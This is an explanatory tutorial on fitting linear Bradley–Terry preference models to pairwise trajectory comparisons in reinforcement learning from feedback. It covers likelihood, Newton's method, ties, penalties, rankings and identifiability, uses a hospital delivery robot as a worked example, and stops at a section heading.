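# Fitting linear preference models from pairwise trajectory comparisons in reinforcement learning from feedback

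## The setting: rollouts, features and a labeller who compares them

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. People usually specify the reward as a formula, but for many tasks nobody knows what formula to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that looks about right will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

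Reinforcement learning from feedback replaces the reward formula with a labeller's judgements. In its most common form, the labeller, a person or another model, compares two runs of the agent and picks the better one. A statistical procedure fits a reward to many such comparisons, and the agent trains on the fitted reward. Most current systems fit a large neural network. An older and simpler choice is a weighted sum of known features, where only the weights have to be learned from the comparisons. The theory is most complete for this linear case, but the weights and the resulting behaviour can still be wrong in several ways.

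### Policies, rollouts and features

A policy gives the probability that the agent will take each possible action in each state of its surroundings. Running the policy once produces a rollout, or trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions that occurred. A segment is a piece of a trajectory, often a second or two long.

The designers of a hospital delivery robot, for example, want it to get parcels to the ward without brushing past people, so they give it two features, progress and clearance. Each rollout lasts 100 steps. At each step, progress is the ground the robot gains towards its destination, in tens of metres, and clearance is the distance to the nearest person in metres, capped at 3 and divided by 100. Summing each feature over the rollout gives the trajectory features, Phi, which are the total ground gained and the average capped distance to the nearest person.

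In symbols, a step in state s with action a has a feature vector phi(s, a), and

Phi = the sum of phi(s, a) over all steps of the trajectory.

The weights, w, hold one number per feature. The reward for a step is w·phi(s, a), so the total reward of a trajectory is w·Phi. Suppose the labeller's true weights are w = (1, 2). Rollout A goes straight down a busy corridor and has Phi = (4, 1), meaning it gains 40 metres and stays an average of one metre from people. Rollout B takes a quieter route and has Phi = (3, 2). Their total rewards are 6 and 7, so B is the better run. With these weights, one more metre of average clearance is worth 20 metres of progress.

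The robot's designers don't know that w = (1, 2), and the labeller could not tell them. The labeller watches videos of the robot and does not see its feature values. Using this model means assuming that Phi captures everything the labeller cares about in those videos.

### Why the labeller compares instead of scoring

Labellers compare trajectories instead of marking each one out of ten because people find it difficult to say how much numerical reward an action or a trajectory should get. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) make this point in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, and add that people often cannot demonstrate a good motion for a robot arm with many joints. Statisticians had met the same difficulty with scoring in taste tests. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, treats pairs as the design for experiments with no natural measuring scale, and adds that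 judges of taste or smell tire, so it helps to give them few samples at a time.

Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains and equally useful for learning what people prefer. Each comparison provides at most one bit of information, but labellers can answer quickly, which partly makes up for this. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, labellers watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds on average to answer, so a whole experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Earlier work by Akrour and colleagues had asked about whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues estimate that using short clips instead gave them about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time.

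The labeller could instead compare single actions. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) explains that few methods do this because an expert has to know where an action leads to judge it well, whereas a trajectory shows its outcome. However, a preference between trajectories does not identify the moment that decided it. A reward that adds up over steps handles this by assuming that each step contributes only according to its features.

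### The linear preference model

Write z for the feature difference, the Phi of the first trajectory in a pair minus the Phi of the second. The linear preference model is the assumption that

P(the labeller prefers the first) = sigmoid(w·z), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

For rollouts A and B, z = (1, −1) and w·z = −1, so the labeller picks A about 27 percent of the time and B about 73 percent. If two trajectories have the same total reward, the labeller picks each with probability one half. As the gap in reward grows, the labeller almost always picks the one with the higher reward.

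Because the labeller's answers are partly random, the proportion of answers favouring each run measures how far apart the two runs are. A labeller who always picked the better run would reveal only their order. (Christiano and colleagues used a simulated labeller of this kind in part of their experiments.) The proportion also fixes the size of w. Doubling the weights to (2, 4) does not change the exchange rate between progress and clearance, but A's share of the answers falls from 27 to 12 percent.

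*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen derivations of the model and its sigmoid curve. One of the oldest assumes that odds multiply along a chain, so that the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C equal the odds of A over C. The logarithms of the odds then add. For this to hold for every triple, the log-odds of each pair must be the difference of two scores, one for each item. Converting the log-odds back into a probability gives the sigmoid, and setting the score of a trajectory to w·Phi gives the linear preference model.

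People may not behave this way. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) names two assumptions in the model, that preferences depend only on differences in reward and that they are transitive, and states that both fail in practice. Bradley, however, had long experience with food and consumer tests and found that the model usually fitted well. When it did not, one of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and judges seemed to be reacting to it. This kind of failure is the main concern for a reward built from a fixed list of features.

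In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, noted that an observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions, and used the proportions to place things like handwriting specimens on a scale. Thurstone's curve came from the normal distribution and in practice gives very similar results to the sigmoid. Ernst Zermelo arrived at the sigmoid version in the late 1920s while rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found it again in 1952, so it is called the Bradley–Terry model. One of their examples compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. The first judge preferred diet one in 1 of its 10 comparisons and the second judge in 7, which shows that pooling labellers can hide disagreement between them. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Bradley-Terry model*, credits A. Springall (1973) with making the log of each item's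 strength a weighted sum of known variables, which is essentially the linear preference model. In 2017 Sadigh and colleagues used comparisons of trajectories to learn a reward for simulated driving, choosing each pair to be informative. The same year Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots, and from 2019 laboratories applied the method to language models.

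### One training iteration

The robot's designers do not collect all their comparisons at the start, because at the start the robot has nothing worth comparing. They work in rounds:

1. Run the current policy many times and record each rollout with its Phi. In the first round the policy is close to random.
2. Form pairs of rollouts, or of segments.
3. Show each pair to the labeller and record the answer.
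4. Add the new comparisons to those stored from earlier rounds.
5. Fit w to the stored comparisons.
6. Train the policy to collect as much of the fitted reward w·phi(s, a) as possible, then go back to step 1.

Published versions differ in the details. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a loop that keeps all segments in one store and draws random pairs from it. Christiano and colleagues ran the rollouts, labelling and fitting at the same time, each feeding the next, and chose policy-training methods that could cope with a changing reward. They also let the labeller call a tie, which they counted as half a preference for each segment, or decline to compare, in which case they discarded the pair. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) still describes the same basic cycle of sampling, fitting and training.

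The process is circular because the weights shape the policy, the policy determines which rollouts exist, and the rollouts determine which feature differences the labeller sees. Sadigh and colleagues stress that the learned reward depends strongly on the trajectories in the training phase. If the robot's early routes all run through empty corridors, clearance is at its cap in every rollout, the second entry of z is always zero, and we can't learn how much clearance matters from the labeller's answers, however many we collect.

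Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) note in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* that when each round of policy training is slow, designers collect larger batches of labels between rounds and may need more labels in total.

### Where linear models turn up

In the most familiar case, control, a person writes the features by hand. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) used seven features for driving, including alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, and a penalty for reversing. The model must be linear in the weights, but the features can be nonlinear functions of the raw measurements. Two of the seven fall off exponentially with distance from the lane centre and from the road's edge, which doesn't make the model harder to fit. More recently, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had language models write the features as short programs.

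The setting also includes language models, where a rollout is one response to a prompt and the labeller compares two responses to the same prompt. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual reward model as a language model with a linear layer on top, which turns the hidden state at the last token (the vector of numbers the network has computed by the end of the response) into a single score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports reward models of this design that start from Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. If the developer freezes the network and trains only the top layer, the hidden state is Phi, the layer's coefficients are w, and the linear preference model holds exactly. If the rest of the network trains as well, which is common, Phi changes during the fit and the linear theory no longer applies exactly.

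Sometimes the objectives are already known and only the trade-off between them has to be learned. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) learns weights over separate reward components from pairs of trajectories. In one test, the agent makes deliveries but can also stop to help people or clean. The hospital robot is an example of this case as much as of hand-written features.

With a linear reward, the quantity that the fit minimises is convex (bowl-shaped) in w, so a standard optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. The weights are also easy to interpret. A designer who sees a negative weight on clearance knows that something has gone wrong, but would struggle to spot the same fault in a neural network. Statisticians have also studied the error in the estimates. Bradley derived their large-sample variances for the original model in 1955, and Springall's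 results cover the version with features. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose a linear reward to make their procedure for selecting informative pairs possible.

A linear model cannot represent anything outside its feature list. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, warn that hand-coded features can yield models that misjudge the user or perform the task badly. In a driving scenario, adding one feature learned by a neural network improved the prediction of people's answers. In the hospital robot example, a labeller may mind a close pass far more at high speed than at low speed, and no choice of two weights can express that. The designers could add a third feature, speed multiplied by closeness, if they thought of it. In the simulated robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, the true rewards were quadratic in the features, so a linear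 model could represent them once the list included squares and products. It is much less clear what features anyone would list for Atari games or a backflip.

### Three meanings of convergence

Papers on this subject say that a method "converges" and can mean quite different things by it.

Numerical convergence means that the optimiser finds the weights that best fit a fixed set of comparisons. This has long been routine for the original Bradley–Terry model. Bradley reports that about ten passes of the classical algorithm typically give four correct decimals, and credits L. R. Ford with proving in 1957 that the algorithm converges.

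Statistical convergence means that the estimated weights approach the labeller's true w as comparisons accumulate. An optimiser can find the best-fitting weights for a dozen answers about the hospital robot and still return (3, 0.5) because noise happened to skew the answers that way. More answers help only if their feature differences vary in the right directions, which the empty corridors prevent.

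The designers ultimately care about policy convergence, meaning whether the robot's behaviour approaches the best available under the true weights. Theorists often measure it by regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with always using the best policy. Abdelkareem and colleagues report that, when the environment's dynamics are known, their algorithm for linear rewards has regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

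Reinforcement learning can produce a bad policy even when the reward weights are correct, and a good policy doesn't require exact weights. If the true weights are (1, 2), a fit of (2, 4) overstates the labeller's consistency by a factor of two but ranks every route the same way. If the hospital has only two routes to the ward, A's and B's, any positive weights that put clearance above progress will lead the robot to take the right one.

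## Writing down and maximising the likelihood

By the fifth step of a training iteration, the hospital robot's designers have collected comparisons and need to estimate the weights w. Each comparison consists of a feature difference z and an answer y, which is 1 if the labeller preferred the first trajectory and 0 if they preferred the second. The maximum likelihood estimate is the w that makes all the answers together most probable.

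### The function to minimise

Under the linear preference model, the answer y = 1 has probability p = sigmoid(w·z), and y = 0 has probability 1 − p. If the labeller answers each comparison independently of the others, the probability of the whole set is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns maximising into minimising. This gives the negative log-likelihood:

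L(w) = −(the sum over comparisons of [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]).

Machine-learning papers usually call it the cross-entropy loss. Substituting the sigmoid for p and simplifying gives a more convenient form:

L(w) = the sum of [ln(1 + e^(w·z)) − y(w·z)].

The slope of ln(1 + e^x) is sigmoid(x), so the gradient of L is

g = the sum of (p − y)z.

Each comparison adds (p − y)z to the gradient of the negative log-likelihood, where z is the feature difference, p is the predicted preference probability and y is the observed label. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so the sum of pz over all comparisons equals the sum of yz. The fitted weights therefore reproduce the observed total for every feature, though predictions for individual comparisons may be wrong.

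The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so differentiating again gives the information matrix:

H = the sum of p(1 − p)zz′.

Here zz′ is the square matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the jth entry of z times the kth. The answers do not appear in H. For given weights, a comparison's contribution depends only on its feature difference and on how uncertain its answer is, measured by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a pair with such a predictable answer to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

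The curvature of L along any direction v in the space of weights is v′Hv, where H is the information matrix. This equals the sum of p(1 − p)(v·z)², and L is convex because every term is zero or positive. For some sets of answers, however, no finite weights minimise L.

### Logistic regression without an intercept

L(w) is also the function that logistic regression minimises when its inputs are feature differences. Logistic regression is the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits Bockenholt (1988) with writing the Bradley–Terry model as a logistic regression. The designers can therefore use ordinary statistical software, but they have to switch off the intercept, a constant that the software normally adds to w·z.

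The model has no intercept because, as Shen and colleagues explain, adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward leaves the preferences unchanged. The constant cancels in the difference. Without an intercept, the order of a pair is also irrelevant, since swapping the two trajectories turns z into −z and y into 1 − y, which leaves L(w) unchanged. An intercept would represent a tendency to favour whichever clip came first, and designers who suspect this tendency can add an intercept. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes the classical version, due to Davidson and Beaver (1977), which multiplies the strength of the first-presented item by a constant.

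*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies the same fit to votes between pairs of chatbot responses on a French comparison site. Each row of the data has +1 in the column for model A, −1 in the column for model B, and the differences between the two responses in features such as formatting. The fit is plain logistic regression with no penalty on the coefficients. The Python library scikit-learn adds both an intercept and a penalty by default, so its default settings would not reproduce this fit.

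### Fitting the robot's weights

Suppose a new labeller joins the hospital project, with true weights that nobody knows, and answers 30 comparisons of three kinds:

| Feature difference z | What the first rollout offers | Times the labeller picked it |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 metres more progress, same clearance | 8 of 10 |
| (1, −1) | 10 metres more progress, one metre less clearance | 6 of 10 |
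| (0, 1) | same progress, one metre more clearance | 5 of 10 |

Fitting the first 20 comparisons requires no algorithm, because two weights can match two proportions exactly. The progress weight is the log-odds of 8 in 10, which is ln(8/2) = 1.39. The progress weight minus the clearance weight is the log-odds of 6 in 10, which is ln(6/4) = 0.41, so the clearance weight is 0.98. At these weights, one more metre of average clearance is worth about 7 metres of progress.

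Under these weights, the labeller would be expected to pick the safer rollout in the last ten comparisons about 73 percent of the time, but they picked it only half the time. No pair of weights matches all three proportions, so the fitted weights can only approximate them.

Gradient descent repeatedly moves w a small distance against the gradient, w ← w − ηg, where η is the step size. At the starting point w = (0, 0), every p is one half, so the gradient's progress entry is (5 − 8) + (5 − 6) = −4 and its clearance entry is −(5 − 6) + (5 − 5) = 1. With η = 0.1, the first step gives w = (0.4, −0.1), where clearance counts against a route. Later steps correct this, and after about twenty of them both weights are within 0.005 of the answer.

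Newton's method also uses the curvature. It replaces L near the current weights with the quadratic that has the same slope and curvature, and jumps to the bottom of that:

w ← w − H⁻¹g.

At zero every comparison has p(1 − p) = 0.25, so each group of ten contributes 2.5zz′. The sum is

H = [5, −2.5; −2.5, 5],

with a semicolon between rows. The determinant is 25 − 6.25 = 18.75, and the first step is

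(5 × 4 − 2.5 × 1, 2.5 × 4 − 5 × 1) / 18.75 = (17.5, 5) / 18.75 = (0.933, 0.267).

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) solves a problem with the same three feature differences by replacing the sigmoid with its tangent at zero, 1/2 + x/4. That approximation is equivalent to this first Newton step. Repeating the calculation with the updated p values gives:

| Newton steps taken | Weights | Predicted picks out of 10, in the order above | Gradient |
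|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 5.00, 5.00, 5.00 | (−4, 1) |
| 1 | (0.933, 0.267) | 7.18, 6.61, 5.66 | (−0.215, 0.055) |
| 2 | (0.992, 0.283) | 7.30, 6.70, 5.70 | (−0.002, 0.001) |
| 3 | (0.993, 0.283) | 7.30, 6.70, 5.70 | (0.000, 0.000) |

The fitted weights are about (0.99, 0.28). As a check, the observed total of yz is 8(1, 0) + 6(1, −1) + 5(0, 1) = (14, −1), and the predicted picks give the same total, (7.30 + 6.70, −6.70 + 5.70) = (14, −1). The prediction is off by 0.7 picks in each group, too low for the first and too high for the other two. This misfit is unremarkable, because even if the linear preference model were exactly right, chance alone would produce one at least as large in roughly two out of five such datasets. But the weights now imply a very different trade-off, with a metre of clearance worth only 2.9 metres of progress.

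Newton's method can overshoot from a bad starting point. With only the first ten comparisons and a starting progress weight of 5, the curve is so flat that the next step lands near −24. Software guards against this by shortening any step that fails to reduce L. For language models, the size of H is a bigger obstacle. If Phi is a hidden state with 8,192 entries, H has about 67 million, so developers usually use some form of gradient descent instead.

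Different algorithms apply when each trajectory has its own free score and there are no features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) distinguishes this classical estimation problem from the regression on features that reward modelling needs. The classical algorithms update one item's strength at a time from its wins and losses. *On rankings in multiplayer games* (2026) derives Zermelo's original update and a newer one by Newman from the same zero-gradient condition. They work on the robot's data only because three rollouts, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), produce all three feature differences. Each weight is then the score of one of the first two rollouts relative to the third. With four or more rollouts and still only two features, the scores can no longer vary freely, so these updates don't apply directly.

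### Ties and graded answers

Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a preference for each trajectory, which amounts to setting y = 1/2 in the same likelihood. The comparison then contributes (p − 1/2)z to the gradient, which pushes the two predicted rewards together. Other values of y can express degrees of preference, and the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes labels anywhere between 0 and 1 for answers such as "slightly better". A label of 0.75, fitted alone, would put w·z at ln 3, or 1.10.

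Half-labels are convenient, but the preference model assigns no probability to a tie, so they don't correspond to anything the model says the labeller can do. Two older models treat a tie as a third possible answer. In the notation used here, Rao and Kupper's (1967) gives

P(first preferred) = sigmoid(w·z − a) and P(second preferred) = sigmoid(−w·z − a),

with the remaining probability going to a tie. The number a ≥ 0 is the lead a trajectory needs before the labeller has even odds of naming it the winner. Davidson's (1970) model makes the three answers proportional to

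e^(w·z/2) for the first, e^(−w·z/2) for the second, and ν for a tie,

where ν ≥ 0 controls how common ties are. Designers can estimate a or ν along with w. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) does so by gradient methods, with scores that depend on features.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that Davidson's model preserves the odds of one item over the other, and Rao and Kupper's does not. So if Davidson's model is right, the answers left after discarding ties still follow sigmoid(w·z), and discarding ties wastes data but does not bias the weights. Counting each tie as half a win for each trajectory does bias the weights. For example, with w·z = 1 and ν = 1, the labeller prefers the first trajectory 51 percent of the time, prefers the second 19 percent, and calls a tie 31 percent. Counting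 ties as halves gives the first trajectory 66 percent, which corresponds to w·z = 0.66. If Rao and Kupper's model is right, discarding ties makes the fitted weights too large.

The more elaborate model doesn't always predict better. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) compared Davidson's model with three simple rules for handling ties: counting a win for both sides, counting half a win for each, and dropping the tie. Davidson's model did clearly worse on measures of predictive fit. That test ranked algorithms by their performance on datasets and involved no human judgement, so it is weak evidence about labellers. The choice between these methods hardly matters when ties are rare.

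### A different curve

The sigmoid follows from an assumption about noise. Suppose the labeller perceives the difference in reward, w·z, plus a random error, and picks the first trajectory if the sum is positive. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that a logistic error of unit scale yields the Bradley–Terry model. A normal error yields the probit model, in which P(first preferred) is Thurstone's cumulative normal curve evaluated at the linear reward difference w·z.

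The negative log-likelihood remains convex under the probit model, but the weights are on a different scale. On the robot's first 20 comparisons, the probit weights are (0.84, 0.59), while the logistic weights are (1.39, 0.98). The ratio is almost the same, so a metre of clearance is still worth about 7 metres of progress. The sizes of probit and logistic weights are therefore not directly comparable.

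The two curves differ more in how they treat mistakes on easy pairs. If w·z = 10 and the labeller picks the worse trajectory, that comparison adds about 10 to the logistic L. In the probit version, where the equivalent gap is about 6, it adds about 21. A few such mistakes can therefore distort a probit fit more than a logistic one, which is a reason to prefer the sigmoid when labellers are careless.

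### Penalties, bounds and priors

With few comparisons or many features, the maximum likelihood estimate can be large and erratic. A ridge penalty discourages large weights by adding (λ/2)|w|² to L, where |w| is the length of w and λ sets the penalty's strength. This adds λw to the gradient and λ to each diagonal entry of the information matrix. With λ = 1, the estimate from the 30 comparisons is (0.74, 0.14) instead of (0.99, 0.28).

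The penalty has shrunk the clearance weight by a larger proportion than the progress weight. A metre of clearance is now worth 1.8 metres of progress, down from 2.9, so the penalty has changed which routes the robot prefers. The result also depends on units. If the designers recorded progress in metres instead of tens of metres, the same preference would need a progress weight ten times smaller, and the penalty would barely shrink it. Rescaling every feature to a similar spread before fitting reduces this dependence.

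Theorists often impose a norm bound instead. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) minimise L only over weights of length at most B. The unpenalised answer for the robot has length 1.03, so a bound of 2 would change nothing. A bound below 1.03 would give the same answer as some ridge penalty. Their error guarantees require p(1 − p) to stay above a known floor, and the bound ensures this by keeping w·z within known limits.

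A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over w that expresses the designers' beliefs before they see any answers. Each answer multiplies the density at w by the probability of that answer given w, and rescaling the result gives the posterior. If the prior is normal with mean zero and variance σ² for each weight, the posterior peaks at the ridge estimate with λ = 1/σ². So (0.74, 0.14) is also the posterior peak when σ² = 1. Shen and colleagues approximate the whole posterior with the corresponding normal distribution, whose inverse covariance is H plus 1/σ² on the diagonal.

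*APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library for learning linear rewards, represents the posterior by a collection of sampled weight vectors and updates it after each answer. Its prior can also incorporate demonstrations of good behaviour. The samples give designers a range of plausible weights, which reflects the uncertainty remaining after only a dozen answers better than a single vector does. However, the estimate depends on the prior, noticeably so while data are scarce.

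### If the labeller never makes mistakes

All of these methods assume that answers are partly random. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also consider a labeller who always picks the trajectory with the higher reward. Each answer then becomes a constraint on the weights:

- w·z ≥ ε if the labeller preferred the first trajectory
- w·z ≤ −ε if the labeller preferred the second
- w·z = 0 for a tie.

The small positive margin ε rules out the useless solution w = 0, and a limit on the sum of the absolute weights fixes the scale. Finding a w that satisfies all the constraints is a linear program, which software solves quickly. They suggest this approach for language-model labellers, on the grounds that the Bradley–Terry assumptions arose as a model of human behaviour.

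They take the idea from *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, where Kim, Zhang and colleagues argue that a maximum likelihood fit loses its guarantees if the labeller doesn't follow the assumed preference model. The constraints in that paper's linear program don't require such a model, and the paper constructs an example where the linear program finds the best policy but maximum likelihood doesn't.

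In the robot's data, the labeller picked the first rollout eight times and the second twice when z was (1, 0), so the constraints contradict each other and the linear program has no solution. If the designers keep only the majority answer for each of the first two groups, the constraints become w₁ ≥ ε and w₁ − w₂ ≥ ε, where w₁ is the progress weight and w₂ the clearance weight. Both (1, 0.9) and (1, −5) satisfy them for small ε, provided the limit on the weights is loose enough, so the robot might value clearance almost as much as progress or strongly avoid it. Maximum likelihood gave (1.39, 0.98) because it used the proportions, which the linear program ignores. The linear program suits a labeller who gives the same answer every time and can compare enough varied pairs to narrow the range of weights. For people, it would at least need to allow some constraints to be broken.

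### Rankings of several trajectories

A labeller can also rank K trajectories at once. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to this case is the Plackett–Luce model, in which the labeller picks the best of the K, then the best of those left, and so on. At each stage, the probability of picking a trajectory is its e^(w·Phi) divided by the sum of e^(w·Phi) over all the trajectories still available. The probability of the ranking is the product of these probabilities. The negative log-likelihood is again convex in w, and for K = 2 it reduces to L(w).

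The alternative is to split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fit them as ordinary comparisons. Zhu and colleagues note that OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback, used this method. Under Plackett–Luce, the probability of ranking one trajectory above another is sigmoid(w·z), whatever else is in the list, so the estimate from these pairs also approaches the true weights as rankings accumulate.

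The pairs from one ranking are not independent, however. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, then A must be above C. Three independent coin tosses would produce a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse) a quarter of the time, but a ranking never does. A trajectory that wins one comparison in a ranking is also more likely to win another, even if all three trajectories are equally good. In that case, A beats both B and C in a third of rankings, compared with a quarter of the time if the comparisons were independent.

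Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates are approximately normal around the true w in large samples, and that the full ranking likelihood gives the smaller variance. This is because maximum likelihood makes the best use of large samples when its model is correct, and the split method maximises the likelihood of a different model, in which the pairs are independent. The split method counts the labeller's first choice in K − 1 pairs and the second in K − 2, as if each pair were new evidence, so a single first choice made by chance gets too much weight.

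When all K trajectories have equal reward, the split estimate's variance is larger by a factor of exactly 4(K + 1)(K − h) / (3K(K − 1)), where h = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. A second, more serious problem arises if the designers also compute the uncertainty as though the pairs were independent, because with equal rewards the true variance is (K + 1)/3 times the variance they report.

| K | Pairs per ranking | Extra variance from splitting | True variance ÷ variance assuming independent pairs |
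|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9% | 2.0 |
| 9 | 36 | 14% | 3.3 |

Simulations by Zhu and colleagues fit this pattern. They used three random features and between 10 and 500 rankings. Both errors shrank as the data grew, but the full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for K = 9 than for K = 4. Their guarantee for finite samples looks worse for the full likelihood because it contains a factor that grows with K, but they attribute this to a loose proof.

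The advantage also depends on the labeller building the list from the top. A labeller who picks out the worst trajectory first, then the next worst, produces rankings with different probabilities. The split method needs only the pairwise probabilities to be right, so it can be the safer choice when nobody knows how the labeller ranks the trajectories.

In practice the difference is hard to detect. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had a vision-language model rank images of a simulated robot arm's progress, three to five at a time, and trained rewards on the rankings with both methods. Over three tasks and five random seeds, they found no significant difference in the arm's final success rate after correcting for multiple tests. The largest gap was on pressing a button with K = 5, where the arm succeeded 26 percent of the time with the full likelihood and 7 percent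 with the split method. Their rewards were neural networks, so the linear theory is only a rough guide, but under that theory splitting would increase variance by less than 10 percent at these values of K, which is too small an effect to detect with five seeds. They also report that Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) found that splitting took less computation and sometimes did better in experiments. For short rankings, then, splitting loses little accuracy in the weights, as long as the pairs are not counted as independent evidence.

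## When the comparisons fix a single finite set of weights

Newton's method found a single set of best-fitting weights for the robot's 30 comparisons, but other datasets have infinitely many such sets, or none. The estimate is not unique when different weights predict the result of every comparison equally well, and it is not finite when the fit keeps improving as the weights grow. A dataset can have either problem or both.

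### Features that never differ

The likelihood L depends on w only through the products w·z. If some direction v in the space of weights has v·z = 0 for every comparison, adding any multiple of v to w changes no prediction, so L is flat along v. The estimate can therefore be unique only if the feature differences z span the whole space of weights.

The empty corridors break this condition, with v = (0, 1). If the labeller again picks the rollout with 10 metres more progress 8 times out of 10, the progress weight is still 1.39, but any clearance weight, such as −5 or 50, fits equally well. Software may not report the problem. Newton's method fails because H has no inverse, but gradient descent started from zero returns a clearance weight of exactly zero, because every step is a combination of the z vectors, whose clearance entries are all zero. A ridge penalty also gives zero. The designers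 might conclude that the labeller doesn't care about clearance, and the robot would brush past people once the corridors filled up.

Some flat directions are harmless. Suppose the designers add a feature for the ground still left to cover. For a fixed starting point, it falls by exactly as much as progress rises, so the comparisons determine only the difference between the two weights. Since this holds for every route the robot could take, all the best-fitting weights rank the routes identically. What matters is whether a feature that never differed in the comparisons could differ under a policy that the designers might use. (A feature that differs only slightly leaves the estimate unique but inaccurate.)

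The classical Bradley–Terry model gives every item its own free score. Adding the same constant to all the scores doesn't change the predictions, so statisticians fix one score at zero or make the scores sum to zero. Zhu and colleagues require the weights w to sum to zero. That constraint suits free scores, but applied to w it would exclude the robot's true weights of (1, 2).

Free scores have a further problem if the items fall into groups that no labeller has compared with each other. The scores in each group can then shift by a separate constant without changing the fit. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, call the probability that an item in one group beats an item in another "arbitrary", since every value from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well. Shared features can remove this problem. If the robot works in two hospitals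 and labellers compare routes only within each one, the same two weights apply in both, and the comparisons can determine them. But the comparisons couldn't determine a third weight for a feature that marks the hospital.

### The missing zero point

A constant added to every trajectory's reward cancels in comparisons and doesn't affect which trajectory is best, but a constant added to every step can change which is best. Suppose labellers compare clips of equal length, and the robot's runs end when it reaches the ward. A bonus of 1 per step and a penalty of 1 per step fit the clips equally well, but a large enough bonus makes the robot delay reaching the ward, and a penalty makes it hurry. Comparing whole runs of different lengths would distinguish the bonus from the penalty, because the number of steps would then be a feature that differs between runs.

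Demonstrations leave more about the reward undetermined than comparisons do. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that even unlimited demonstrations from a standard model of a noisy expert cannot rule out "potential shaping", which adds to each step's reward the change in some function of the state. Without discounting, these additions sum to the function's value at the end of a clip minus its value at the start, so comparing clips that start in the same state but end in different ones can reveal them.

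The missing constant also matters if the hospital asks whether the robot is good enough to use at all. Fitted rewards of 6 and 7 rank two routes without showing that either is acceptable. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows how the missing constant can defeat a safety test. A dueling bandit is a learner that repeatedly shows a user two items and records which one the user prefers. The learner in this paper must also stay close to the performance of a trusted baseline.

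In one example, every item has features (1, u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. If the learner must keep at least 90 percent of the baseline's value, the true weights are (0.5, 0.225). The first feature is the same for every item, so weights of (0, 0.225) predict the same answers and remain plausible however long the learner runs. Under those weights no item is worth more than 0.225, but the baseline is known to be worth at least 0.5. A safety test borrowed from bandits with numerical rewards therefore returns the learner to the baseline in at least 45 percent of rounds, with high probability, even though every available pair is safe. The regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

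Deb and colleagues avoid this by scoring an item on how likely the user is to prefer it to the best one on offer. Adding a constant to every reward leaves that score unchanged. Their algorithm's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. In simulations with ten features, the algorithm kept at least 99 percent of the baseline's score throughout and had 1.39 times the regret of a learner that ignored the constraint. They also note that the original test would work if it measured every item relative to the known value of the baseline.

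Designers who need an absolute standard can therefore include a reference trajectory whose standing they know. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) assumes a "do nothing" policy with a value of zero on every objective. A parked robot would still keep some distance from people, so its features would not all be zero. For the hospital, a run that the ward staff consider barely acceptable would be a more useful reference.

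### Several objectives

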